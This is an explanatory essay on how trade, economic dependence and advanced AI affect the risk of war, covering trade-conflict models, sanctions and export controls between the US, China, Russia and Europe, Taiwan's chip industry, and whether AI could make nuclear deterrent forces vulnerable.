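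In the simplest version of their model, suppose that peace is worth 100 to the two countries together, and that a country which expects to get $w$ from war claims that it would get

$$25 + \tfrac{2}{3}w.$$

If each side really expects 35 from war, each claims 48.3. The claims add up to less than 100, so the two sides can settle for 50 each. If each expects 40, each claims 51.7. The claims then add up to more than 100, so the two sides fight, expecting a total of 80 when they could have shared 100. The less the two sides lose by fighting, the more often bargaining fails in this way.

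Trade enters through the cost of war. Let $b$ be a country's imports from its rival and $m$ its imports from everyone else, both as shares of its income. The cost of war, also as a share of income, is roughly

$$C = \frac{\sigma\lambda}{\sigma-1} + \tau_b b - \left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma-1} - \tau_m\right)m.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of each country's productive capacity that war destroys, and $\sigma$ measures how easily buyers can replace one product with another. War raises the cost of trading with the rival by $\tau_b$ and with everyone else by $\tau_m$. The chance that a dispute becomes a military conflict is then

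$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{C}{V}\right)^2,$$

where $V$ measures how much each side knows that the other does not.

In an invented example, war destroys 10 per cent of productive capacity, adds 30 per cent to the cost of trading with the enemy and leaves other trade unaffected, and $\sigma$ is 5. A country that imports 10 per cent of its income from its rival and 20 per cent from everyone else would lose 15 per cent of its income in a war. If it doubled its imports from the rival, it would lose 18 per cent. If it instead tripled its imports from everyone else, it would lose 14 per cent, because it would rely less on the goods that war destroys. Trade with the rival therefore discourages war, while trade with others slightly reduces the loss from war.

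Martin and colleagues then estimated how the risk of conflict in 2000 would have changed if trade had returned to its 1970 level. These are their averages for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart.

| Level of trade | Chance of a military conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Actual level | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
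| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

By this estimate, thirty years of globalisation made conflict between nearby countries about a fifth more likely. The effect was extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart. The United States and China are much further apart than that, but most distant pairs have little to fight over, so an average across them is a poor guide to two powers with serious disputes.

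To show that trade caused these differences, the researchers looked for events that changed a pair's trade without otherwise affecting whether its members fought. One was the reduction of European tariffs for poor countries from 1971. Another was economic growth in other countries, excluding countries that had ever fought either member of the pair. Both effects of trade appeared in this test. But a booming neighbour could also supply money or weapons, so its growth might affect the chance of conflict through something other than trade.

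Other researchers dispute that trade with the rest of the world makes two rivals more likely to fight. Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun used 243,225 observations from the same period and found that trade between two countries and openness to world trade both reduced conflict. The claim that trade with a rival discourages conflict therefore has broader support than the claim that trade with other countries encourages it.

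Governments may understand some of this. In later work on free trade agreements, Martin and Mayer found that two countries have more political reason to sign one when they are open to world trade, since they then have less to lose from fighting each other. But a recent war makes an agreement harder to negotiate, so the countries that most need this protection may struggle to get it.

### Capital, wealth and alliances

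Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) moved attention from trade to investment and development. Using data from 1950 to 1992, he argued that open capital markets, economic development and similar foreign policies explained why democracies rarely fought each other. Open capital markets help prevent war by letting leaders show they are serious without using force. A threat of war frightens investors, so a leader who makes one and accepts the losses is probably not bluffing.

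Gartzke found that rich neighbours fought less, which he attributed to the declining value of land in modern economies. But rich countries can also send forces further, and he found that wealth made conflict more likely between distant countries whose interests differed. An earlier paper, *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* (Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal, 2003), examined fatal disputes from 1885 to 1992 and found that trade reduced them whether countries were rich or poor, while democracy did so only when countries were sufficiently developed.

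Allan Dafoe's *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011) showed that Gartzke's conclusion about democracy depended on leaving out some communist countries and the years before 1966, on including controls for region, and on a mistake in how the model accounted for time. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), by Kosuke Imai and James Lo, calculates that an overlooked cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain all of the peace between democracies. When Imai and Lo tested economic explanations, financial openness was strong enough only in the 1980s, and only with Gartzke's measure of democracy. Together, the two critiques make it unlikely that economics accounts for all of the peace between democracies, though neither shows that capital markets have no effect on conflict.

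Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei offered a different account of how trade might prevent war in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2015). In their model, a country is safe if it and its allies are strong enough to defeat any group that might attack. But alliances are expensive, so countries drop any they do not strictly need for defence, which leaves some country vulnerable. Without trade, no set of alliances is both peaceful and stable. Trade gives countries another reason to keep their allies and a reason not to attack them, since an attacker would lose that trade.

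The historical record fits this model. Since 1950, the rate of war per pair of countries has been roughly a tenth of what it was before, while the average number of allies per country has risen from between two and three to more than ten. Jackson and Nei found that countries which traded heavily with their allies fought fewer wars with anyone. But these are correlations, and the change came just as states acquired nuclear weapons.

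### Trade, nuclear weapons and American protection

After 1945, trade grew especially quickly among countries that the United States had promised to defend. Western Europe and Japan became rich, opened their markets and stopped fighting their neighbours while American troops were stationed there. Studies whose data begin in 1950 may therefore credit trade with a peace that the United States and its nuclear weapons helped to keep.

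Martin and colleagues partly address this problem. Their results held when they accounted for alliances and for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. But their alliance measure shows only whether the two countries in a pair were allied with each other, not whether an American guarantee to one of them had deterred the other.

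Evidence from before 1945 avoids the problem, and Oneal and Russett found that the benefits of trade extended back many decades before the Cold War. But Barbieri found that heavy interdependence increased disputes in the same period. Between 1885 and 1939, the average level of world trade had no significant effect on disputes, mainly because trade was higher just before the First World War than it was between the wars.

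More recent research identifies causes better but usually studies milder outcomes than war. In *International Friends and Enemies* (2024), Benny Kleinman, Ernest Liu and Stephen Redding used the rise of China and the falling cost of air travel as natural experiments, because both affected some countries' trade much more than others'. Countries that came to benefit more from a partner's growth also moved closer to it politically, for example in how they voted at the United Nations. This is some of the best evidence that economic ties cause political change, although a government can vote with a partner for years and still fight it over territory.

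### From ordinary trade to AI-driven abundance

None of these studies tests Drexler's argument directly, because wealth, trade and dependence are different things. Suppose a country's trade with its rival is worth 5 per cent of its GDP. If AI multiplied both its GDP and that trade by a thousand, the share would still be 5 per cent, and Oneal and Russett's results would give no reason to expect fewer disputes. If GDP grew a thousandfold but trade only a hundredfold, the share would fall to 0.5 per cent. Both countries would be much richer, but each would lose a smaller share of its wealth if they stopped trading.

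If AI instead made countries extremely dependent on each other, the studies would support different predictions. Oneal and Russett report that the benefits of trade rise quickly at first and then level off, while Barbieri found the greatest danger at the highest levels of interdependence. Neither study had data on anything like a thousandfold increase in output.

Martin and colleagues' model is more useful here because it separates things that the word "abundance" combines. In their formula, the cost of war is a share of income, so making everyone richer does not change it. A change in $\lambda$, the share of productive capacity that war destroys, would. Drexler's argument also depends on $\lambda$, which would be large if war wrecked data centres and factories and small if an attacker could capture them intact. The studies of trade did not estimate how $\lambda$ affects the risk of war.

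The model also complicates Drexler's hope that uncertainty will restrain states. Uncertainty that both sides share equally does not change its results, but private knowledge does, because each side can exaggerate what the other cannot check, and a larger $V$ makes war more likely. Secret advances in military AI would increase private knowledge, while the kind of verification Drexler proposes would reduce it.

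The effect on the risk of war would depend heavily on how many powers shared in the new wealth. In the invented example above, if the world had more than 14 countries of equal size, lowering trade barriers everywhere would make war between any two of them more likely. With only two blocs, lower barriers would make war less likely, because neither bloc would have anyone else to trade with. Martin and colleagues add that their result could also reverse for components that buyers cannot easily replace. A country that buys machines from one partner and the chips to run them from another needs both, so more trade with one would not make it easier to lose the other.

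## Trade dependence as a means of coercion: gas, chips and rare earths

Statistical studies of trade and war usually measure trade by its value, so a million dollars' worth of soybeans counts the same as a million dollars' worth of magnets for fighter aircraft. A buyer that loses its soybean supplier can usually find another, but it may have nowhere else to get the magnets, and a government that controls the only supply can demand something in return for them. The dependence that liberal theorists expect to keep trading partners at peace can therefore also let one coerce the other.

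### Hubs and chokepoints

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why some states are much better placed than others to use trade dependence to coerce. They argue that key global networks usually become more lopsided over time because each newcomer gains most by joining the system that most others already use, so traffic ends up passing through a few hubs that are hard to avoid. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two leading liberal theorists, had expected global networks to have several possible hubs and to become less lopsided.

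One of their main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The banks that founded it wanted to replace slow, insecure telegrams and had no plan to help governments put pressure on one another.

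A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Besides having the hub on its territory, the state needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub in these ways. The United States could collect foreign data from the internet companies and cables within its borders, but it had no institutions for making those companies exclude another country. The European Union could use SWIFT against a country only when all its member states agreed, as they did in 2012, when SWIFT disconnected Iran's sanctioned banks.

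Some markets, such as oil, have no hub that a state could control. Oil has many sellers, so Farrell and Newman think no state can cut off the whole supply. One buyer may still depend on one seller, as Japan depended on the United States for oil in 1941, but Farrell and Newman treat this dependence as an older and separate source of power.

Coercion also gives its targets a reason to leave the network. After Washington barred ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from buying American parts in 2018, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Russia reacted similarly when Western politicians talked of cutting it off from SWIFT after it annexed Crimea in 2014. President Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on" and predicted that sanctions would drive other countries to find alternatives to the dollar.

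### Russian gas and the invasion of Ukraine

Russia and the EU both depended on their energy trade, and both found this hard to change. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's imported gas and more than half of Germany's, while oil and gas provided about 45 per cent of the Russian government's budget. Most of the gas moved through fixed pipelines. Europe could not quickly replace it, and Russia could not sell it elsewhere, because its western Siberian fields had no pipeline to China.

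Each side seems to have expected the other to give way. Russian leaders had seen the EU respond to the annexation of Crimea with limited sanctions that spared gas, and in 2015 several European companies had joined Gazprom in a new pipeline to Germany, Nord Stream 2. They probably expected Europeans to protest at a larger invasion of Ukraine but keep buying gas. European governments had relied on trade with Moscow since the 1970s, and many of their leaders thought Russia would not risk losing its best customers. In the months before the war they also threatened severe sanctions, but Putin invaded on 24 February 2022. In April the German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had supported Nord Stream 2 as foreign minister, admitted he had been wrong.

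Putin seems to have misjudged the Europeans too. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. Russia is unlikely to have left so much money within their reach if it had expected this, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody who tried to predict the sanctions had imagined it. The EU also cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, but initially spared those that handled energy payments. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimated that the EU paid Russia about €57 billion for fossil fuels in the first hundred days of the war. Energy dependence did more to limit the EU's response than to deter Russia from invading.

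Russia then used gas to put pressure on Europe. It stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria in April, reduced the flow through the first Nord Stream pipeline in June and July, and halted it around the start of September. European wholesale prices rose above €300 per megawatt-hour in August, compared with about €20 in an ordinary year. Governments spent hundreds of billions of euros to protect households and firms, bought liquefied gas from the United States and elsewhere, and continued to support Ukraine. By 2024 Russia's share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 19 per cent, and Gazprom had reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

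Defense Priorities' *So long to the capitalist peace* (2022), an opinion piece from an American think tank, somewhat overstates the case when it calls Russia's invasion of Ukraine a "real-time refutation" of the theory that economic ties prevent war. The strongest ties were between Russia and the EU, which did not fight each other, and Russia's trade with Ukraine had fallen sharply since 2014. The gas trade was supposed to protect Ukraine, a third country, but most versions of the theory don't claim that trade between two parties protects others.

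Even during the war, Russian gas kept flowing to Europe through Ukraine, and Russia kept paying Ukraine for transit, until the two countries' contract expired at the end of 2024.

The case is stronger evidence against the hope that rulers will give up a territorial aim for prosperity. Putin put control of Ukraine ahead of Russia's most valuable export market. Like Germany and Russia in 1914, each side also believed the other would back down.

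### From chip controls to a truce

In the contest between the United States and China, each country controls some supply-chain hubs. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also covered chips made in other countries with American tools or software, which in practice meant nearly all advanced chips. The United States still needed help from allies, because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and Japanese firms make other essential equipment. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

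China's strongest trade leverage is in rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors and guided missiles. China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Refining is the chokepoint, because a country that mines its own ore may still have to send it to China for processing.

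China began to use this position in earnest after the Biden administration widened the chip restrictions in December 2024. It responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors or weapons. In April 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on nearly every trading partner, and China introduced controls on seven rare earths. As the two governments retaliated, some American duties on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026).

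In September, after a summer pause, the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by a firm already on it. In October, China announced that its controls would cover any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value, even if a foreign company made it abroad. This copied the reach of the American chip rules. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025).

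Neither threat took effect. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended its October controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended the new ownership rule, so China had used its control of rare earths to win at least one concession on technology. Trump still refused to let Nvidia sell China its latest Blackwell chips, although in December he agreed to let the company sell a less advanced chip, the H200.

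China has kept some of its export controls on critical minerals, although the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) claimed that it would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed ones. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and that China still forbids sales to American military users. China could therefore restore the wider restrictions at short notice.

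The two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, and it was still in force in late November 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters would need a licence to supply any data centre that offered these companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

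China did not retaliate by restricting minerals. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 January. The next day Washington proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, which the truce allowed, and warned that it might double the rate. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade official quoted in Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*, thinks the threat is partly meant to secure shipments of rare earths.

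### Did mutual vulnerability restrain them?

The sequence suggests that mutual vulnerability limited the trade war but did not end the rivalry that had caused it. Once each government had shown that it could hurt the other, both withdrew their most damaging threats and then avoided steps that would have ended the truce. The United States still kept its most important chip controls and added to them, because it cared more about keeping AI capability from China than about cheaper imports.

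Other things may have restrained them too. The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip* mentions voters' anger about the cost of living, which contributed to the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and made higher tariffs risky for Trump. Xi also had reason to want calm before a Communist Party congress in October 2027. Trump credited their friendship. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes him telling Xi that they will never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If he is right, the restraint may not last under their successors.

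Any restraint that comes from dependence may also wear away during a truce. Suppose a new restriction is worth $G$ to the government that imposes it, and its rival will retaliate with probability $q$ and do damage $R$. The government does better to hold back when

$$q > \frac{G}{R}.$$

If the restriction is worth 10 and retaliation would do 25 in damage, a 40 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. If stockpiles and new refineries reduce the damage to 12, the chance has to be above 83 per cent. These figures are invented, but both countries are trying to reduce the damage from retaliation, $R$. Tom's Hardware noted that China's suspension would give foreign companies time to stockpile rare earths and find other suppliers. China had meanwhile forbidden its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's AI chips, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent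 to almost nothing within a few years.

The episode supports Mulligan's observation that interdependence in Europe before 1914 moved rivalry into trade and finance. It does not test whether economic ties would keep the two countries from war, because they were bargaining over tariffs and licences and neither was close to using force.

### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan is where trade dependence would most affect whether war breaks out. The Chinese government claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea that this industry protects Taiwan in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*.

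The shield is supposed to restrain China because an invasion would cut off chips that Chinese factories need, and to draw in the United States because its economy needs them too. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its annual output. Brooks's argument about conquest applies here in an extreme form, because China could not avoid much of this loss by capturing the factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers of materials, software and spare parts in Europe, Japan and the United States.

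It is hard to know how much Taiwan's chip industry has protected it so far. China did not invade in the decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, chiefly because it lacked the ships and aircraft and expected the United States to intervene, and both obstacles remained after the industry grew. Beijing also treats Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty, and Russia's losses in Ukraine suggest that a government may accept heavy losses for such an aim.

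American efforts to make chips at home could weaken the second half of the shield, the American interest in defending Taiwan. TSMC began mass production in Arizona in late 2024, and in 2025 it raised its planned investment in the United States to $165 billion. It expects the Arizona site eventually to provide about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity. Most production would stay in Taiwan, so the United States would still depend on the island for years. In late 2025 some chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. But an American president who could count on a domestic supply for weapons and the most important data centres might be less willing to risk a nuclear war over Taiwan. Others answer that the United States had reasons to protect Taiwan long before it needed the chips, such as the island's position between Japan and the Philippines, and that factories in Arizona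 would help the United States keep fighting.

Export controls weaken China's reason for restraint. Since late 2024, American rules have stopped TSMC from making most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so China has less to lose if TSMC's factories are destroyed. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, argued in 2025 that the controls had made an attack on TSMC more attractive for this reason, and that the United States would be safer if China also relied on Taiwan's chips.

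Rivalry over AI could make the problem worse. Suppose the United States has 100 units of AI computing capacity and China has 20. After a war that destroys TSMC's factories, the United States can maintain only 40 and China 15. Both are worse off, but the American lead has fallen from 5:1 to less than 3:1. A Chinese government that cared mainly about relative gains, and believed that AI would decide the balance of power, might see an advantage in that. It would still have to accept the loss of the less advanced Taiwanese chips that its industries use, severe damage to its trade, and possibly war with the United States. Those risks probably protect Taiwan more than the chips themselves do.

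### Would advanced AI make states need each other less?

Existing AI has made a few suppliers more important. A large US data centre probably contains processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, made with Dutch and Japanese machines. Some of its electrical equipment may contain metals refined in China.

In *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND essay posted in July, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) conclude that AI will make it harder for governments to depend less on others. They describe a "geopolitical AI stack", the layers of capability a country needs to turn AI into national power. Middle powers hope for more influence in a world with several centres of power, but they may fall further behind the great powers. The leading powers will also struggle to turn an advantage in AI into dominance, because they will still need outside resources and other countries,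 and will have trouble adopting the technology and coping with its effects on society. Ahmed and Chorev therefore advise governments to manage dependence by building up their own capacity while helping to shape international cooperation.

This argument is convincing for the supply chains of 2026, but less certain for advanced AI as this debate defines it, which could do the research needed to replace foreign supplies. Rare earths, for example, are fairly common in the earth's crust, and China dominates refining largely because it spent decades building plants and tolerated the pollution. AI that could design cleaner processes, run automated refineries or invent magnets without rare earths could end the dependence. Copying ASML's machines would be much harder, since they contain parts from many specialised suppliers and rely on experience that nobody has fully written down, but this too is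 a problem of engineering knowledge. A lack of copper ore or cheap energy is a physical shortage, though better recycling and solar power might reduce it.

Trade could continue even if a state could make everything at home. Its machines, land and energy would still be limited, so it would gain by concentrating on what it made relatively cheaply and buying the rest. But those gains come from differences between countries. If two states ran similar AI systems and robots, their relative costs would converge and they would have less reason to trade, except in minerals and other things that depend on geography. Foreign customers would also matter less if a government could distribute the output of automated factories to its own people.

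Countries without their own advanced AI could become much more dependent on those that have it. If their hospitals, banks and factories ran on AI systems in American or Chinese data centres, the provider's government might be able to see what they were doing and switch the service off. This would combine Farrell and Newman's panopticon and chokepoint effects in a single hub. The American rule of November 2026 is already meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in countries such as Malaysia. The American government could use the same kind of rule to deny AI services to any country that displeased it.

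Drexler's arguments about shared prosperity apply wherever the prosperity comes from, but how prosperity affects coercion depends on its source. Suppose two economies each grow from 100 to 1,000. The table shows how much each would lose if trade between them stopped.

| Output if trade stops | A's loss | B's loss | Who can coerce whom through trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 400, B 400 | 60% | 60% | Each can hurt the other |
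| A 990, B 990 | 1% | 1% | Neither can hurt the other much |
| A 990, B 400 | 1% | 60% | A can coerce B |

All three rows describe the same tenfold growth. If each state would fall to 400 without the other, both have a strong reason to keep the peace, but each can also threaten to cut the other off. By Copeland's reasoning, either might go to war if it expected to be cut off. If each could produce 990 alone, neither would lose much if an embargo or a war ended their trade. Peace would then depend on how much a war would destroy directly and on whether they had anything to fight about.

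Two states that depend on each other's exports are unlikely to become self-sufficient at the same time. The first to do so can threaten the other with an embargo without fearing one in return. Its rival would probably see this coming, because new mines, refineries and chip factories are hard to hide, and would know that its own embargo would soon have little effect. China, for example, would have the strongest reason to cut off rare earths shortly before American substitutes were ready.

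## Whether AI could make nuclear forces vulnerable

As long as a state can answer an attack with nuclear weapons, there is a limit to what even a much richer and more advanced rival can force it to accept. Some writers think advanced AI could remove this limit by helping the rival find and destroy the state's nuclear weapons, cut them off from the leaders who control them, or shoot down any surviving missiles that are launched.

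Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined these possibilities in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay and an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They expect second-strike forces to survive, but with serious downsides. Pimpale is more worried in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He thinks a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s.

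### Accuracy and sensors

Nuclear forces were becoming easier to attack before anyone expected much from AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued this in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), which the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* summarises. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a missile in a hardened silo, and by 2017 the chance was about 90 per cent. By Schelling's formula for surviving missiles, an attacker would have needed 49 warheads in 1985 for a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo, but only two in 2017.

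Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains two further effects of accuracy. In older plans, a warhead that missed could explode close enough to wreck the next one aimed at the same silo. Modern warheads rarely miss, so a second is needed only in case the first fails in flight. Accurate warheads can also be less powerful and explode high enough to avoid most fallout. Such a strike could kill far fewer civilians, which might make it easier for a leader to order.

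The evidence is weaker for forces that hide. Navies keep their data on submarines secret, so Lieber and Press relied on the Cold War, when the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Ludvik points out that this history does not show how vulnerable submarines are now. *Correspondence* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) includes the objection that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of American submarines. Lieber and Press also analysed how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but acknowledged that the results do not apply to countries as large as Russia and China.

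### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find, mainly because seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels far through water, but it bends and scatters, and shipping noise drowns out a quiet submarine. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other.

AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals. Winter-Levy describes a system that would merge sonar data with readings from magnetic sensors and from satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up a submarine's faint wake on the surface. But better analysis cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor. The magnetic disturbance from a steel hull weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive detects the hull only about 2.2 times as far away. Covering 50 million square kilometres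 of ocean would also take more than 600,000 sensors, even with no overlap, if each could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away. Some would have to sit in waters where the other side could destroy them.

Pimpale proposes searching for submarines from space with large constellations of satellites. Some would use radar to look for wakes, and others would carry lasers that he thinks could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. The lasers need clear weather, and the radar works only in some sea conditions. He accepts that satellites would give only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine between sightings. Most existing drones have short range and few ways to report a submarine's position without revealing themselves.

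The submarine's owner can respond at each step by building quieter boats, sending them deeper, jamming sensors, or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where aircraft and ships protect them. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy recommends, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

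Forecasts of that kind assume a familiar rate of progress. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, and the last would enter service facing sensors that its designers had not expected in its lifetime. This scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. The same acceleration would also produce better decoys and quieter machinery, but a navy can replace decoys much faster than it can replace hulls.

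The Cold War offers some evidence that such gaps can open. Soviet submarines were noisy in the 1960s and 1970s, and many had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union eventually built quieter submarines and kept more of them near its own coast. According to Winter-Levy, the American advantage was never great enough for a disarming strike, because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

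### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which can leave their bases in a crisis and hide in forests or tunnels. AI is better suited to finding these trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China also displays its launchers in parades, so a system could learn to recognise them from the many pictures available.

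An attacker does not need to know exactly where a launcher is, because a nuclear warhead can destroy one some distance away. If a launcher travels at speed $v$ and the attacker's last sighting is $t$ hours old when the warhead arrives, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of

$$A = \pi (vt)^2.$$

If a mobile missile launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and was last seen half an hour ago, it could be anywhere within an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead can destroy a launcher anywhere within 50 square kilometres, the attacker needs about 25 warheads to cover that area. With a sighting only ten minutes old, the attacker needs three. These figures are invented, and they overstate the task because launchers mostly keep to roads, but they show why faster analysis matters so much. Driving faster is a simple countermeasure. Doubling the launcher's speed would raise the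 number of warheads needed after a ten-minute-old sighting from three to about 11.

Other countermeasures are just as simple. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, dummy launchers, and moving at night or under cloud, although cloud does not stop radar. In a war the defender could also shoot down satellites. A state with much weaker AI could do most of this.

Decoys can defeat even a good detection system. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 900 dummies, and an AI system recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but also mistakes 5 per cent of the dummies for launchers. The attacker would have to hit 144 targets and would still miss one launcher. If better dummies fooled the system half the time, the attacker would have to hit 549 targets.

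Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation has argued for some years that this contest could favour the side that hides. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), he and Andrew Lohn reported on workshops in which nuclear and AI specialists considered the years up to 2040. Some doubted that AI would ever be capable of finding hidden nuclear forces, while others expected opponents to deceive or hack any system that tried. Geist and Lohn concluded that AI could undermine deterrence by 2040, and that states' beliefs about its capabilities might matter as much as the capabilities themselves.

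Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) describes AI as a "fog of war machine" that would improve deception instead of giving commanders a clear view, an idea Lonergan (2025) uses in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. A defender can use AI to choose how its decoys move, when they transmit and how much heat they give off. The defender also controls much of the data that the attacker's system has to learn from. The attacker must see through every trick, while the defender only needs to leave enough doubt to make an attack too risky. The weakness in this argument is that the defender may not know which tricks still work, and might keep relying on a decoy that its rival has learned to recognise.

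### Attacks on command systems

An attacker could try to block the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that accurate weapons and better sensors have already made command systems in particular less likely to survive. Radars, satellites and communication stations are exposed, and AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts. AI would not help much against bunkers about 700 metres underground, which an attacker can find but probably cannot destroy.

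Of the ways AI could make nuclear forces vulnerable, Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most likely and the hardest to assess. The American command network alone has more than 150 systems, many with backups that use different software and frequencies. An attacker would probably have to stay undetected inside several of them for a long time. A defender that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also could not test its software on the real network, and a model of the network would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence. The defender would also be using AI to find and repair the flaws the attacker hoped to exploit.

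Pimpale agrees that an attacker is unlikely to hack a warning system outright, but suggests that AI such as Anthropic's Mythos, a 2026 model that is good at finding software flaws, could delay a warning or make leaders doubt it. A short delay could be very damaging for silo-based missiles, which must launch before the incoming warheads arrive, but it would not expose a submarine at sea.

Some states have also arranged to retaliate even if they lose their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that an attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to set off retaliation if its leadership was gone. Automating launch decisions more widely would create new dangers.

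### Missile defence and the cost of attack

Existing missile defences could stop only a few of the missiles that survived a first strike. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one, but it would run out of interceptors after eleven warheads. The chance of stopping all eleven would be about 63 per cent.

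A country defending against a missile attack has less than half an hour to detect it, predict the paths of warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could speed up the tracking and help distinguish warheads from decoys. But the attacker can add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors, and it can disguise its missile tests to mislead an AI system that learns from them. It can also use weapons that do not fly through space, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing and that is meant to cross an ocean.

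Kent found in the Cold War that defence cost more than attack. Pimpale's main argument is that AI could reverse this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI lowered one side's costs so much that it could build interceptors for $100,000 each, while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, that side could afford to outbuild its rival. With the same fall in costs, it could also afford the satellites and drones that search for submarines and launchers.

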